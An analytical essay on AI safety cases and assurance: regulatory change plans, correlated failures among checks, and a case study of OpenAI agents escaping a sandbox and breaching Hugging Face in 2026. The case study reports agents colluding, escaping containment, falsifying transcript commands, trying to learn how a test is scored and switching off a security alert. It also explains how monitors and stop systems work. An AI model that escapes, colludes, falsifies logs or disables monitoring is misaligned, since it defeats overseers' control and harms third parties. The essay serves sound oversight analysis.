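Taken strictly, the fourth premise would require a full reassessment after every change. This would be expensive and could make the bank less safe. If fraudsters were already using a weakness, waiting a month for an auditor to approve the repair would probably do more harm than a hasty repair would.

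A manufacturer that wants to update the AI in a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one and the result each must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

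The bank and its supplier could agree on a similar plan. The supplier might be free to retrain the agent on new invoice layouts, provided the retrained agent then handled 3,000 new hostile invoices without making an unauthorised payment. Giving the agent permission to add payees would fall outside the plan and reopen the safety case. The main advantage over an ordinary testing policy is that somebody other than the supplier approves the limits before there is pressure to release an update.

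Such a plan works only for changes that its author can foresee. A manufacturer that retrains a scanner's software on more images knows roughly what the new version will do, whereas the developer of a frontier model often discovers what a new version can do only after training it. A plan could still help with small updates to a released model, but a new generation would need a new safety case.

Somebody also has to monitor the agent between assessments. A certifier's yearly surveillance audit may reveal that Birch has stopped keeping records, but it is too infrequent to catch a bad update in time. Suppose an update made the agent obey 1 in 20 of the hostile invoices from listed suppliers. The bank would make about five fraudulent payments a year, and if the update arrived the day after an audit, it might make all five before the next audit. A clerk who compared payments with deliveries every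 week would probably catch the first fraudulent payment.

Few companies pay outsiders for this sort of monitoring. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and campaign groups, helped to run a workshop for AI assurers in Glasgow. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that post-deployment monitoring is the service the assurers' customers request least. At the workshop, 52% of participants called low demand for assurance one of the field's biggest gaps. When asked how to increase demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, including registers of AI uses and systems for reporting incidents.

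These are the views of people at one workshop, many of whom would benefit from more demand. Companies may also monitor their own systems, in which case they wouldn't ask an assurer to do it. But if nobody monitors a system, the fourth premise becomes a guess once the system is updated.

### Who may set the threshold?

Regulators in older industries often express the fifth premise as a number, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public. It also proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Even when a risk is below these limits, companies must reduce it further where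 reasonably practicable.

OpenAI uses a similar severity threshold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition doesn't specify a probability. The British limit specifies both severity and probability, so an assessor can compare a risk estimate with it.

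The definition comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with legal duties in mind. That document states that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders decide when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce any change and to check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A rival's carelessness makes the world more dangerous, so it is a strange reason for the public to tolerate more risk from OpenAI.

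A developer could object that nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a frontier model precisely enough to put a number on it. The objection has some force, because showing from experience alone that an event has an annual chance below 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 years without one.

But a numerical limit is useful even when the evidence can't show that a system meets it, because everyone can then see the shortfall. A board that reads "we cannot show that this risk is below 1 in 5,000 a year" knows that it is taking a gamble, which it might not realise if it read "the risk is sufficiently minimised". The objection also has no bearing on who should set the limit. Measuring a risk takes technical skill, but deciding how much of it other people must bear takes authority over them or their consent.

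Standards, robustness and assurance cannot supply the authority to accept a risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. A standard can state a threshold that a legislature or regulator has chosen, and assurance can check whether the risk is below it. A bank that deploys an AI agent has a simpler solution, since it could promise to refund every customer who loses money to the agent's mistakes. Its shareholders would then bear the losses, which its directors are entitled to accept. This solution does not work for systems whose mistakes can kill people, because a refund cannot make up for a death.

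### Why several checks help less than they seem to

A supplier may test an agent, a laboratory may test it again and an auditor may review both sets of results. How much this should reassure a board depends on whether the three checks miss the same flaws. Suppose each check misses 10% of serious flaws. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of serious flaws get past all three checks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the checks always miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 10% and the second and third checks add nothing.

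Real checks are likely to fall somewhere in between. Let $m$ be the share of flaws that each check misses, and $c$ the share that all three miss for a common reason. If the other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^3$$

Suppose each check misses 10% of flaws ($m$ = 0.10) and a fifth of those misses are common to all three, so $c$ = 0.02. If the checks miss the remaining flaws independently, about 2.05% of all flaws get through. This is about twenty times the 0.1% that the board would expect from multiplying the three miss rates.

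| Overlap between the checks | Flaws missed by three checks, out of 10,000 | After a fourth check of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10 | 1 |
| A fifth of each check's misses common to all | 205 | 200 |
| All misses the same | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, any check of the same kind would miss nearly all of the 205 remaining flaws, so adding a fourth catches only about 5 of them. A much worse check, one that missed half of all flaws but did so independently of the others, would do far better, reducing the 205 to about 103.

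When the supplier, the laboratory and the auditor all miss the same problem, a common reason is that they use the same threat model. If they all assume that fraudsters are outsiders, none of them will test what a dishonest listed supplier could do. Another reason is a shared test set. A supplier that trains its agent against a public collection of attacks will get a good result from any laboratory that uses the same collection. Assessors may also all depend on the developer's data, so that an error in its logs misleads them all. Finally, an AI monitor built from the model it watches may accept the same bad reasoning as that model.

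The bank can't measure $c$ directly, because nobody has a list of the flaws that every check missed. But it can ask each assessor where its threat model, tests and data came from. If all three name the same sources, the bank should treat their reports as only slightly stronger evidence than a single report.

### Testing the argument on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had judged it safe enough to run these agents, with their normal safeguards reduced, in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The five premises apply to that decision too, although it was not a decision to deploy in the usual sense. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage and never intended to.

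Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

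OpenAI had designed the sandbox to prevent uncontrolled network traffic, but its requirements didn't account for many agents pooling their discoveries. The company now warns that such agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that reviewers may miss when they assess each weakness separately.

The second premise was false as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws. They were also under unusual pressure, because the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A sandbox that contains agents with solvable tasks may not contain hundreds of agents that are stuck and keep trying.

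The failure of the third premise is the hardest to excuse, because people at OpenAI had several chances to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs that the company missed or didn't act on, and OpenAI gives the dates:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
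- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline and made repairs, but their leaders did not realise what the messages between agents meant.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July.

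Employees of the company running the tests decided to let them continue, and the staff with the most relevant knowledge did not make that decision. An outside reviewer who had seen the May and June reports together might well have objected.

The fourth premise failed because the models inside the sandbox kept changing. OpenAI later found that one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly rewarded it for probing its surroundings. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents were already exchanging messages. The sandbox's record of holding earlier models was therefore weak evidence that it would hold this one.

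As for the fifth premise, Hugging Face and its users bore much of the risk but had no say in how much was acceptable. OpenAI could reasonably accept risks to its own servers, but not to another company's.

The breach also shows how two seemingly separate protections can fail together. Isolating agents from one another and isolating them from the internet both depended on one internal server that supplied software packages, and agents misused it to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI now wants its controls to be independent, so that a single compromised service can't open a route to the outside.

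### Which check might have stopped it

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says its August version would have alerted the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in a later replay of the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach.

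The replay is encouraging but was not a fair test, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue. The rule OpenAI introduced afterwards may matter as much as the monitors. It requires responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

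A second incident gives better evidence, because it was new to the monitors. On 20 September a model in training got past the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked much better than in July, but the sandbox failed again despite two months of repairs.

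The safeguards that OpenAI puts around its public products might also have prevented the breach. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the software and instructions it uses for customers, and found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. It had left these safeguards out of the original test to measure the models' full capabilities, so containing the models depended on the sandbox and the staff watching it.

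Outsiders can confirm only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues worked from data that OpenAI supplied. When they pointed out that it was incomplete, the company, to its credit, invited them back and gave them a broader set. They could confirm what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their remit, so the dates of the missed warnings and the claims about the monitors depend largely on OpenAI's own account.

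Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, making a command look different from the one the agent had run. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read. If OpenAI is wrong, every check based on those logs is vulnerable to the same falsification.

The two investigations also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for the answers to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. Both could have played a part, but the right fix depends on the reason, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent trying to learn how it will be scored. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators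 to establish the causes of such incidents and whether the developer's planned measures would address them. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. But California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, describes it as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. No court has tested this allegation yet, and the 80 incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. If the figure is even roughly right, though, OpenAI should assess how often its safeguards fail instead of treating the breach as bad luck.

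### OpenAI's layers of protection

The first changes came in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which may help explain why the company had not done this before.

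In November OpenAI described a system with four layers: training models to behave as intended, sandboxes to contain them, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. During research OpenAI relies heavily on containment. Once staff start using the model, a tight sandbox is no longer practical because the model needs access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then depends more on the model's behaviour, blocking safeguards and live monitoring. After public release OpenAI must also deal with misuse among millions of outside users.

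OpenAI built a central stop system to act on alerts. According to *Control Room*, it halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the stop system itself fails. If an alert came 15 minutes after an escape, as in September, and responders used their full 30 minutes, the model would stop about 46 minutes after it escaped. In July, that would have left more than a day to spare. But it would still be too slow for agents that could do serious damage within half an hour.

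The layers are a clear improvement on a sandbox with no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, and they especially support the second and fourth premises. How much they help depends on whether they fail independently. HeadTopics describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notices and switched off a security alert. One misunderstanding caused two layers to fail, the model's good behaviour and the monitoring meant to catch its mistakes.

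OpenAI has shown that it will halt work when a layer fails. IT之家 reports that after the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. But OpenAI itself decided both to stop and to start again.
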